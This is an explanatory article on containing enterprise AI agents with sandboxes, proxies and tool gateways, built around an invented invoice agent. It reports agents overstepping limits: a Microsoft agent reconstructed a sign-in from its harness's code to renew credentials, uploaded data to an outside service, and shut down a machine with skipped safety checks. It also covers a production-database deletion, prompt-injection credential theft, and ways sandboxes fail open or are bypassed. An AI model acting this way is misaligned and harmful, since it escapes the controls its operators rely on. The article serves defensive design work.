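# Sandboxes and proxies as boundaries for AI agents in enterprise systems

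## What sandboxes and proxies do for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or calling business software, and using the result to choose the next one. Companies now let agents act on their code, documents and accounts, where a wrong action can delete records, leak data or move money. Good training makes wrong actions rarer. Sandboxes and proxies, which are ordinary software outside the model, limit the harm from those that still happen by restricting what any action can affect.

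A sandbox is an environment for running code in which software outside that code limits its use of files, processes, the network and computing resources. Sandboxes range from restrictions on a single process to complete virtual machines. The host is the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs. A proxy is an intermediary that forwards or refuses requests, and an agent with access to business systems generally needs two. The first, an outbound proxy, carries all network traffic leaving the sandbox and allows or refuses each connection. The second, a tool gateway, sits between the agent and the business systems and controls which tools the agent can see and which of its calls go through.

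### From the model's output to an effect

In an invented example, a company's accounts department uses an "invoice agent" to match supplier invoices to purchase orders, which record what the company agreed to buy and at what price. The agent runs Python scripts on a shared folder where the invoices arrive, reads the finance system to find the orders, and drafts payments of up to $5,000. A person approves each draft before the company pays.

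An AI agent's model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a folder or draft a payment by itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, databases and other systems where those actions take place.

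*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for a named operation with stated arguments. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

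In one pass, the invoice agent's model might request a list of new files, write a script to extract the totals and have the harness run it, look up a matching order in the finance system, and request a draft payment. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that agents generate their actions from context and goals instead of following fixed paths like conventional software, so the content they process can influence what they do. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. Every invoice comes from outside the company, so any of them could contain such instructions.

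Software outside the model can refuse an action at several places along this path. The harness can leave an operation off the tool list, or check a call before carrying it out. When a call runs code, the operating system can refuse to open a file or start a process, and the outbound proxy can refuse a connection. The tool gateway can reject an operation on the finance system, and so can the finance system itself. Software can also inspect the result before it reaches the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that tool calls in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the company's agents for programming and for office work, go through proxies that enforce network and file policy and can examine what a tool returns.

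These checkpoints differ in what they can monitor. A check in the harness covers one request to run a script. Once the script starts, it may open a thousand files and contact ten servers without another tool call. Only the operating system and the network can intercept those actions individually.

### Why each limit needs the others

If the company builds only the outbound proxy and configures the agent's programs to send their traffic through it, the limit is advisory, meaning it holds only if the code uses the proxy. A script can bypass it by opening its own connection. The sandbox makes the limit enforced, meaning it holds whatever the agent's code does, by blocking every route out except the proxy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this design in Claude Code's sandbox, where code can reach the internet only through a local connection to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.

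The sandbox depends on the proxy just as much. With no network, the invoice agent could not reach the finance system, and with an open network, it could send out any file it can read. Anthropic describes the dependence as mutual, because a compromised agent could send out sensitive files if the network were not isolated, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if files were not isolated.

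However, neither the sandbox nor the proxy interprets payment operations. An outbound proxy that checks only destinations treats a request to draft a $400 payment and a request to change a supplier's bank details identically, as connections to the finance system. The tool gateway can tell them apart because it handles the operation and its arguments. It also covers tools that never run inside the sandbox. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, must enforce their own limits.

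A gateway can in turn be useless if the agent's code has another way to reach the same system. A script that has the finance system's password and can reach its address doesn't need the gateway. The usual remedy is to keep the password out of the sandbox. Claude Code on the web does this for code repositories. Anthropic explains that the software inside the sandbox holds only a restricted credential, and that a proxy checks this credential and the requested change, for instance that it goes to the configured branch, before attaching the real credential. The agent gets its work done and, according to Anthropic's deployment guide, never sees the real credential.

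The permitted interface is the full set of operations, arguments and destinations that the proxies together let the agent use. A company normally writes it as an allowlist, where anything not listed is refused, because nobody can list in advance every harmful thing a program might try.

### The reference monitor

A standard for judging such controls dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and some of those people wrote their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, observed that existing systems gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against users who deliberately tried to bypass the controls. The study's remedy was based on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs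 against what the program's user is authorized to do. It also checks the kind of use, so permission to read data does not allow a program to change it.

Anderson set three requirements for a working version:

1. It checks every access, including those the operating system makes on a user's behalf.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test until they are assured that it is correct.

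The demand for smallness came from experience with operating systems, which then ran to 100,000 instructions or more. Much of that code was fully privileged, and Anderson judged the systems virtually impossible to validate.

The standard suits agents because it never depended on the controlled program behaving well. Anderson also noted that the danger grows with the user's ability to program. A user who can only submit fixed transactions has fewer ways to attack the system than one who writes code, but still has some. An agent that writes and runs Python is a high risk by this measure.

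For a sandbox with proxies, checking every access means covering every route by which the agent's code can affect anything outside. If one route is missed, the code can use it to bypass the checks on the others. When the component that should check an action is missing or broken, a proxy that fails closed refuses the action, while one that fails open allows it, so actions go unchecked until the fault is fixed. Resistance to tampering means that the agent's code cannot rewrite the allowlist, the proxy or the proxy's settings. Keeping the gateway small is the hardest requirement to maintain, because each new business rule makes it larger and its behavior harder to test.

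A company can tell the invoice agent in its prompt never to touch payroll data, but Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, conclude that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's criteria. Nothing forces the model to check the rule before it acts, other text in the same prompt can counteract it, and nobody can verify a large language model by inspection. The monitor therefore has to be outside the model. Tests of written restrictions on tool use, covered with the limits on business actions, show how often they fail in practice. Li and colleagues also compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found 65 of them missing, most of them protections.

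Even a perfect monitor enforces only the policy it has. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules for agents, has a checker whose core functions are backed by mathematical proofs, but the checker cannot enforce a rule that the company forgot to write. If a compromised directory returns the wrong address, the checker will correctly apply its rule to the wrong address. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the agent's system boundary, notes that whether an action is legitimate often depends on where data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that must either allow or block each action will therefore sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through. Anderson was similarly modest about the mechanism, calling it a device for containing programs and not a model of secure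 computing.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the security risks that the limits must contain into three kinds, according to where the harm begins. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness, such as bypassing a tiresome check or running a destructive command the person does not understand. Model misbehavior is a harmful action by the agent that no one asked for. External attackers work through the tools, files and networks that the agent uses, by prompt injection or by conventional attacks on the harness and the proxies.

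A model can misbehave without sinister intent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes an agent that pursues a goal of its own, which the company said it was not then seeing in practice, from one that misjudges how far an action's effects reach and one that is overeager. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction and another that attempted changes to a production database. Better models make fewer mistakes, Anthropic writes, but they are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

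A limit on an agent's environment works without anyone having to identify the cause of a harmful action. If a password never enters the sandbox, no code in the sandbox can send it out, whether the attempt stems from a careless user, an overeager model or an attacker.

### Why approval and training do not suffice

The simplest safeguard is to ask a person to approve each risky step. Claude Code began this way. It could read files freely but needed approval to write them, run commands or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew, a pattern known as approval fatigue. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

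Most permission prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove inattention. A controlled study in the August account is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than employees would, so careful staff may well do better. These lower stakes are a less likely explanation for the decline over a session.

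Requiring human approval has a drawback even when people pay attention. Drawing on a year of running an operations agent at Microsoft, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) argue in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system, one click at a time. They reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

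A sandbox makes that kind of selectiveness possible. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that allows reading, allows writing inside the project folder, and blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, though the figure doesn't measure harm. People who see about a sixth as many prompts can give each one more thought, and the commands that no longer trigger a prompt run inside the sandbox.

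Training the model to resist manipulation also helps, and it has improved quickly. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Newer Claude models did better with auto mode, in which a second model judges tool calls before they run. None of 720 attempts succeeded in an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, though those attempts covered 72 scenarios and the testers had tuned them against an older model. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the people did, but let 11% through. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

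Sandboxes and proxies can stop some attacks that reach the model as instructions from its user. In February 2026, in an internal exercise that Anthropic describes, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that read like routine task instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such deceptions work in general. It does show that defenses that look for departures from the user's wishes can fail completely, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. A file limit that kept the credentials out of reach would have prevented the theft, as would an outbound control that blocked the transfer whatever the reason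 for it.

### What the invoice agent must not do

Part of the accounts department's work may not need an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, advises organizations to consider lower-risk solutions for repetitive tasks. A fixed script can match an invoice to an order when the supplier, order number and total agree exactly. The agent is worth using for the invoices that don't match, such as when a supplier misquotes an order number or bills for half a delivery.

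The harms to prevent there could come from an attacker, a clerk or the agent itself. An attacker posing as a supplier could plant instructions in an invoice that make the agent draft a payment to the wrong account or send other suppliers' prices and bank details out of the company. A clerk in a hurry might tell the agent to split a $9,000 invoice into two drafts, each under the ceiling, or might paste in a prompt that arrived by email. Without any prompting, the agent could also alter an invoice file so that a match succeeds, delete originals it mistakes for duplicates, use a password left in the shared folder to open payroll records, or run a script that fills the disk and stops everyone else's work.

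The person who approves payments can stop only some of this, because that person sees payment drafts but not stolen prices or deleted files. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so people evidently can scrutinize an agent's proposals when the question seems worth the effort. An approver who gets five drafts a day may review them as carefully as those users review plans, but one who gets two hundred, most of them correct, is closer to a programmer clicking through permission prompts.

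## Deciding what runs inside the sandbox and who can change its limits

The invoice agent consists of several programs, and a sandbox limits only those that run inside it. The company has to decide where to run the harness, the Python scripts that the model writes, the tools that read and edit files, and the connector to the finance system. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, outside any sandbox the company builds. In its guidance on isolating Claude Code, Anthropic points out that prompts and the files the agent reads go to the provider with or without a sandbox.

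A sandbox's limits apply only to what runs inside it. Whether they stay in force depends on who can change them, and in current products a user or a project's own files can often loosen them.

### Three placements

The company can put the whole agent inside the sandbox, so that the harness, the tools and the generated code share one boundary. Red Hat, a software company that is building a platform for running agents, recommends this for developers' laptops and automated build systems, where the host holds real credentials that the agent should never see. The boundary protects the host from every part of the agent, but it does not protect the harness from the generated code, which can read the harness's files and may be able to change them. The sandbox must also give the harness the access it needs to run. Claude Code, for example, must be able to contact its model provider and write to its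 own configuration folder. Anthropic warns that a session with write access to the wrong configuration files could add settings that start programs outside the sandbox at the next launch, so administrators have to deny writes to those files.

Putting only the generated code inside the sandbox keeps the harness out of that code's reach. The harness sends each script to the sandbox and gets the output back. Developers can add this to an existing agent fairly easily, but the harness keeps its credentials and its access to the host. If an injected instruction diverts the model, any operation the harness performs itself, such as opening a file, runs with the harness's full access. Red Hat calls this arrangement a reasonable starting point. For agents with access to production systems, it recommends moving to a sandbox around the whole agent, or to a design that also keeps credentials away from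 where code runs. Red Hat's platform is meant to support all of these arrangements, so it has a commercial interest in companies making that move.

Tools can run outside the sandbox even when everything else runs inside it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through MCP. One for the finance system may need a database or other software that the sandbox lacks. If the server runs outside the sandbox, it has the access of whoever started it, so a flaw in the server exposes the host. A remote MCP server does not run on the company's machines, and Anthropic notes that the server's operator can change how it behaves at any time after the company has approved it.

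### Why Anthropic moved part of Cowork out of its virtual machine

The first version of Claude Cowork ran the harness's loop inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own operating system and access to only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder. No program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception to these limits. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox controls whether the limits apply to each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run without them.

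Cowork's arrangement was strict, but any failure while the virtual machine started made the product unusable, and the agent could not help the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, where they were harder to audit, had dependency problems when the virtual machine updated, and could not work with programs on the host such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

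Anthropic judges that moving the loop had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That is fair as far as the code is concerned, but the host now has a process that acts on the model's requests, which the original design avoided, and the virtual machine no longer limits local MCP servers.

According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, a company can still use an option in the Claude Desktop configuration to make Claude Code run entirely inside the virtual machine for Cowork sessions. However, the virtual machine does not contain the policy files on the user's device, and Cowork sessions never fetch the settings that administrators publish through Anthropic's web console. A company that chooses this stricter arrangement should check which of its other rules still apply to the agent.

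### What Microsoft changed after its incidents

Microsoft reached a similar split from the opposite starting point. Azure SRE Agent, the operations agent behind Mehta and Agarwal's argument about approvals, investigates faults in cloud systems and can act on them. At first, Microsoft ran the agent's harness, generated code, tools and credentials together on one machine, a pattern inherited from coding assistants. Four incidents, none involving an attacker, led to a redesign.

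In an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub credential expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the sign-in procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and stored the new credentials for reuse. Another time, it had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the test image to a free online text-recognition service. It also found a secret in a customer's code, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. After the logging service failed, the agent shut down a virtual machine with only three of five required safety checks done, relying on a remembered case in which a shutdown had been safe.

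Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the harness would not have stopped the sign-in incident, because code on the same machine can read a check, change it or switch it off. The engineers put the agent's reasoning and orchestration in a trusted environment. Each agent's generated code and tools now run in a separate microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The two environments communicate through a narrow interface. Inside the microVM, the agent can install packages and start processes freely, but the policy and the platform's credentials are on a file system it cannot reach. The network blocks connections to any destination the policy does not permit.

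This separation deals with the sign-in and the image upload but does much less about the memorized secret, which arrived in the result of a legitimate request. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model sees them. In the shutdown, the agent misused valid authority without breaching any boundary. For now the agent can read production systems on its own, but a person must approve every change and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft is also building an independent check that considers the operation, its target and the evidence for it. It describes this check as the least settled part of the design.

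An agent that several people share may have more authority than some of them. Microsoft uses the requester's role to determine which tools, memory and network destinations the environment contains before the model starts reasoning. The environment may narrow that person's authority, but the agent must never widen it. Without such a rule, a junior clerk could get the invoice agent to do something reserved for the finance manager, or leave an instruction in shared memory that affects the manager's next session.

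Microsoft kept finding gaps after the redesign. In one, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool. In another, an MCP server could expand what it offered after approval, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. The company says it has closed both. Customers also have reason to check their network settings, because older Microsoft documentation for the product lists unrestricted outbound access as the default but recommends it only for short-lived test environments without sensitive data.

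### What a shell sandbox leaves out

A product's "sandbox" setting may cover only some of the agent's actions. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. Local MCP servers also run outside it, with the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as before a tool call.

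Suppose the accounts department built its agent on Claude Code and marked the payroll folder as unreadable in the sandbox settings. A Python script run by the agent could not open the folder, but the agent's file-reading tool still could unless a permission rule also forbade it. The sandbox's list of permitted domains also does not limit the tool that fetches web pages.

According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, when Codex runs on native Windows, an administrator's ban on reading a file applies to the file tools but not to programs started from the shell. A company therefore needs to test each ban with every tool that can open files.

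Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work. To cover the file tools, hooks and MCP servers as well, a company can run the whole Claude Code process in a container (an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel), in a virtual machine, or under Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the shell sandbox's restrictions to an entire process. Claude Code does not require any of these. A team can keep a standard container configuration with its code, but that does not force people to use it, so the company needs device-management software to stop them from running the agent elsewhere.

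### Who can widen the limits

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. An administrator can turn it on for everyone through managed settings, which take priority over users' own settings, but users still have considerable control over what the sandbox permits.

In Claude Code, an administrator's value for an on/off setting overrides a developer's. But Claude Code combines list entries from every source, so a developer can add a folder to the administrator's list. Anthropic provides locks that restrict the lists of readable folders and network domains to the administrator's entries. Most other settings that loosen the sandbox have no such lock, including the lists of writable folders and of commands exempt from the sandbox. An administrator can therefore require the sandbox but can't stop a developer from exempting a command.

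A command exempt from the sandbox runs with the user's full access to files and the network. This is most dangerous when the command is a script in the agent's working folder, because the agent can edit the script to run any code with that access.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may also ask to run it again outside, and the user's permission mode determines whether a person, a classifier model or nobody reviews the request. In an earlier 2026 edition of its documentation, Anthropic wrote that these retries required the user's permission. The current edition has broader exceptions. A mode that bypasses permission prompts lets the retry run unreviewed, and a rule that approves a command in advance also approves its retry outside the sandbox. Someone who approved a download program to avoid repeated prompts may also have let it bypass the network limits.

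By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing or the platform is unsupported. This fail-open default can leave a company believing that all its machines are sandboxed when some are not. To enforce the sandbox, Anthropic recommends that organizations set a policy that turns it on, prevents Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable, and stops it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. The policy also prevents Claude Code from starting on native Windows, where the sandbox does not run, so Windows users need a supported environment.

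The administrator's policy can fail to apply. Anthropic offers several ways to deliver managed settings, including its web console, device-management software and a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores most settings in the others without warning. If a security team relied on a file on each laptop, another team could cancel most of it by publishing one unrelated setting through the console. A status command lists the sources Claude Code used and skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can have Claude Code combine the sources.

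### Settings that arrive with a project

A project's files can include settings for the agent, which lets the project's author influence the agent's limits. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which allowed code to run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a project that a developer downloaded to review could define a hook in its settings file. Claude Code read that file during startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the hook ran automatically. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed material from the folder before the user had agreed.

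Anthropic fixed this by waiting to read and run a project's configuration until the user accepts the trust prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet. Codex likewise loads a project's configuration files only when the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

The fix still relies on a person answering a prompt, and people who approve nearly every other prompt may approve this one. Version 2.1.285 of Claude Code makes less depend on that answer. When an administrator has disabled retries outside the sandbox, this version ignores project settings that would loosen the sandbox. The previous three releases ignored only a project's list of exempt commands.

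The agent's own code could also change the settings. Claude Code's sandbox blocks shell commands from writing to the files that supply its settings, hooks and MCP servers, even when their folder is writable. Turning off file isolation removes this protection. For the invoice agent, the safest course is to keep the harness's configuration well away from the folder where suppliers' files arrive.

### Limits that only widen

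Exceptions to a sandbox's limits accumulate even when each one is reasonable. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let people set boundaries such as permitted folders or network ranges. Clicks on "always allow" and session-wide approvals kept widening those boundaries, and there was no systematic way to narrow them again. Only two products supported any narrowing: OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, through its administrator policy.

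Wang and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with a case from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. They trace the deletion to a sandbox configuration that allowed writes to production during development work. The survey relied on public documentation, so it may have missed some controls. Its count describes the products as they were in April.

Permissions that expire don't build up. Since version 2.1.271, Claude Code's auto mode can attach network destinations to a single command. The classifier reviews the destinations together with the command, and an approval lasts only while that command runs. By contrast, if a user chooses not to be asked again at an ordinary network prompt, the destination stays open in future sessions.

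### What OpenAI's requirements settle centrally

Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, it runs in a sandbox on the user's machine with network access off. OpenAI gives administrators two kinds of central control. Managed defaults set the values Codex starts with, and users can change them during a session. Requirements are limits that users cannot override. If a user picks a conflicting value, Codex switches to a compatible one and notifies them.

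An administrator can use requirements to forbid running without a sandbox, make the central list of domains exclusive, and restrict MCP servers to those whose name and identity match an approved entry. A central command rule can forbid a command or require a prompt for it, but cannot permit a command. If a higher-ranked source leaves a setting empty, Codex takes it from the sources below, so a single entry in the cloud does not replace a whole policy file.

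An administrator can also limit the choice of permission profiles, which are named sets of limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that once an administrator lists the allowed profiles, Codex blocks all others, including those that future versions add. With this allowlist, the administrator does not have to find and lock each new way of loosening the sandbox. However, any setting that the requirements omit remains unconstrained.

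An organization can require a sandbox and still let some commands run outside it. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the company allows its staff to use only the sandboxed modes, keeps a list of expected network destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But its rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those for viewing proposed code changes or inspecting a group of servers.

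Requirements can also fail open. Codex can fetch them from OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI describes this as best-effort. If the fetch fails and no valid saved copy exists, Codex continues without that layer of requirements. This behavior may differ between versions, so a company that depends on cloud delivery should test it. A requirements file on each machine provides a fallback.

### Assigning placement and authority for the invoice agent

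The invoice agent's users are clerks, who cannot reasonably judge whether a shell command should run outside the sandbox. Anthropic judged the same of Cowork's office users and concluded that when users lack the expertise to approve exceptions, administrators should set an absolute boundary that is always on.

A split like Microsoft's suits this agent. The agent reads files from outsiders, so its scripts should not run on the same machine as the harness, and invoices can wait a few hours if the sandbox fails. The clerks choose which invoices to process but cannot change the sandbox's limits. The table gives one workable assignment.

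| Part of the system | Placement | Who can change its limits | If the control is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Company server, outside the sandbox and beyond the scripts' reach | Platform administrators | The agent does not start |
| Python scripts | Sandbox, with invoices read-only and one writable working folder | Platform administrators | The harness runs no scripts |
| File tools | Same sandbox and folder limits as the scripts | Platform administrators | The harness withdraws the tools |
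| Finance connector | Separate service behind the tool gateway | Finance system's owner and the security team | The gateway refuses every call |
| Network destinations | Outbound proxy, outside the sandbox | Security team; clerks and the agent cannot add any | No traffic leaves the sandbox |
| Settings and hooks | Administrators' folder, never the invoice folder | Platform administrators, after a second person's review | The agent does not start |
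| Exemptions from the sandbox | None at launch | Security team, with an expiry date for each | The command fails and a clerk handles the invoice |

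## Choosing and configuring the sandbox

The invoice agent's Python scripts need to read invoices and write their results to one working folder. Process limits, containers, gVisor and virtual machines can all limit the scripts to this access. They differ in which software blocks forbidden actions, and therefore which software the company has to trust.

To write to a disk, a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. If an instruction hidden in an invoice leads the model to write a script that tries to overwrite another invoice in a read-only folder, that script must make a system call too.

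### How each kind of isolation refuses a write

With process limits, the script runs as an ordinary program on the host. When it tries to open the invoice for writing, the host's kernel checks the request against extra rules for that process and returns an error. Any program the script starts inherits the same rules. On macOS, the Seatbelt framework compares the file's path with the paths its rules allow or forbid. On Linux, the bubblewrap tool starts the script in a namespace, a private view of part of the system. The invoice folder is read-only in that view, so the kernel refuses the write as it would on a read-only disk.

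Two other Linux features, Landlock and seccomp, can add limits. Landlock lets a program give up file access before it runs untrusted code, after which the kernel permits writes only in listed folders. Seccomp filters system calls by type, but it cannot read the file name in a request, so it cannot protect one invoice while leaving another writable. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex on Linux as using Landlock to limit file access and seccomp to block the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap, while Codex on Windows has a native sandbox.

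All these limits depend on the host's kernel, which the script can still call directly. gVisor's developers describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". The rules must also be complete, and the same rules can protect different files on different systems. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the company's sandbox runtime automatically blocks writes to certain sensitive files in a project. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it lists the protected files only at launch, so it misses any that the session creates later.

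A container uses many of the same kernel features but gives the script its own file tree, process list and network. The tree contains only the files in the container's image and the host folders that the company attaches. If the company attaches the invoice folder as read-only, the host's kernel blocks the write, and if the company doesn't attach the folder at all, its path doesn't exist inside the container. This isolation depends on the host's kernel and on the container runtime, the software that sets up the container. A flaw in how the runtime attaches folders can expose part of the host.

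gVisor puts a second kernel between the script and the host. It intercepts the script's system call and hands it to the Sentry, a program that reimplements much of Linux and runs on the host as an ordinary process. The Sentry finds that the invoice folder is read-only and returns an error, and the host's kernel never receives the script's request. When the Sentry needs a file from outside the sandbox, a helper process called the Gofer supplies it. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, administrators can deny the Sentry all direct access to the host's files and make the Gofer perform every file operation.

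gVisor's developers write that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's Linux kernel, which share no code, to escape the sandbox. This protection applies only if gVisor is running, and the developers note that a flaw in the software that launches containers could start a container without it.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, which receives the script's request and refuses it. If the script exploits a flaw to take over the guest kernel, the folder stays read-only only if the software that shares it from the host also refuses writes. Anthropic reports that two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's virtual machine would survive such a takeover because software outside the guest kernel enforces them. A virtual machine depends mainly on the hypervisor, which separates it from the host, and on the code that imitates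 disks, network cards and other devices.

Stronger isolation generally costs speed, compatibility or visibility. The performance figures in the table come from Anthropic's deployment guide.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Speed | Compatibility | Visibility from the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Kernel, installed programs and any files the rules allow | Almost no overhead | Some tools fail, including Docker under Claude Code's sandbox | Processes appear as usual |
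| Container | Kernel and attached folders | Low overhead | Most Linux programs run | Processes appear as usual |
| gVisor | Attached folders; only the Sentry and its helpers call the host's kernel | Calculation runs at nearly full speed; simple system calls take about twice as long; frequent opening and closing of files can be 10 to 200 times slower | Programs cannot use kernel features that gVisor lacks | The host's process list omits the sandbox's processes; gVisor has its own monitoring feature |
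| Virtual machine | Hardware and attached folders | Needs its own memory and a boot; Firecracker, a lightweight type, boots in under 125 milliseconds | Runs a full operating system | Host tools see one opaque process |

A virtual machine is not always the safest choice. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when set up correctly, and notes that a virtual machine's security depends heavily on its hypervisor and device code. gVisor's developers add that this supporting code often runs without a sandbox. They have an interest in the comparison, but two of the three virtual machine engines in a recent study had published flaws of this type.

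### What a comparison of five products found

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products that run code for AI agents. Three use microVMs, one is gVisor itself, and one uses runc, a standard container runtime. The researchers installed each product on the same Linux server with its default settings to find out how well it would protect a company that runs untrusted code on its own machines.

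To measure attack surface, they listed 14 kernel features and devices that past attacks had exploited and counted how many were reachable from inside each sandbox. To measure information leakage, they ran 28 probes for details that identify the host, such as its processor model or disk serial numbers. They also collected published vulnerabilities for the 24 months to May 20, 2026, and compared the engine version in each product with the latest release.

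| Product and engine | Kind | Features reachable, of 14 | Leaks, of 28 | Published vulnerabilities (escape-class) | Engine version in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Intermediate kernel | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| e2b, on Firecracker | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted; not public in e2b's cloud |
| microsandbox, on libkrun | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | 0 (0) | Updated every one to three months |
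| arrakis, on Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |
| daytona, on runc | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |

An escape-class vulnerability could let code in the sandbox affect the host. Some of the vulnerabilities in the table are only potential escapes, because nobody has published a complete attack for them.

The container product did worst on leakage and escapes, as expected, because it shares the host's kernel. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same period, and any that an ordinary program can trigger could threaten a container's host. Inside a microVM, the same flaw would affect the guest kernel first, and gVisor's Sentry blocks most routes to the host's kernel. The attack-surface counts are hard to compare for the same reason. Both microsandbox and daytona score 11, but the reachable features are in a guest kernel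 for microsandbox and in the host's kernel for daytona.

A small attack surface did not rule out serious flaws either. Firecracker had the tightest system-call filter measured, allowing 55 calls to gVisor's 84, yet both of its published flaws could let an attacker escape the sandbox. Both were in code that the filter has to leave reachable, and limiting what an attacker can reach does not fix flaws in the code that remains.

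Libkrun's count of zero published vulnerabilities is weak evidence that it is secure. The researchers found no public program of automated bug-hunting for it and no academic study of it, so its flaws may be undiscovered. gVisor's record is better evidence because its developers test it continuously and publish the results, but a count of published vulnerabilities can still miss bugs that they find and fix quietly. gVisor's recent fixes reached users between 165 and 458 days before the vulnerabilities became public.

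For a company choosing a product, the patching results may matter most. The makers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released their fixes on the day they disclosed each flaw, and runc's makers did the same with one exception. The long delays came from products that kept an old engine version. Arrakis stayed on its old version through 12 upstream releases, two of which fixed serious vulnerabilities. Daytona, which had the weakest isolation of the five, had every runc fix from the period. A company that chooses a microVM for its isolation still needs to ask who updates the engine and how soon.

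Product settings can also weaken a sound engine. The researchers checked whether an administrator could add seven further Linux protections. Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that rules out four of them, and it does not let administrators cap the number of processes. Runc supports all of these protections, so a company that builds its own container could do considerably better than Daytona's row shows.

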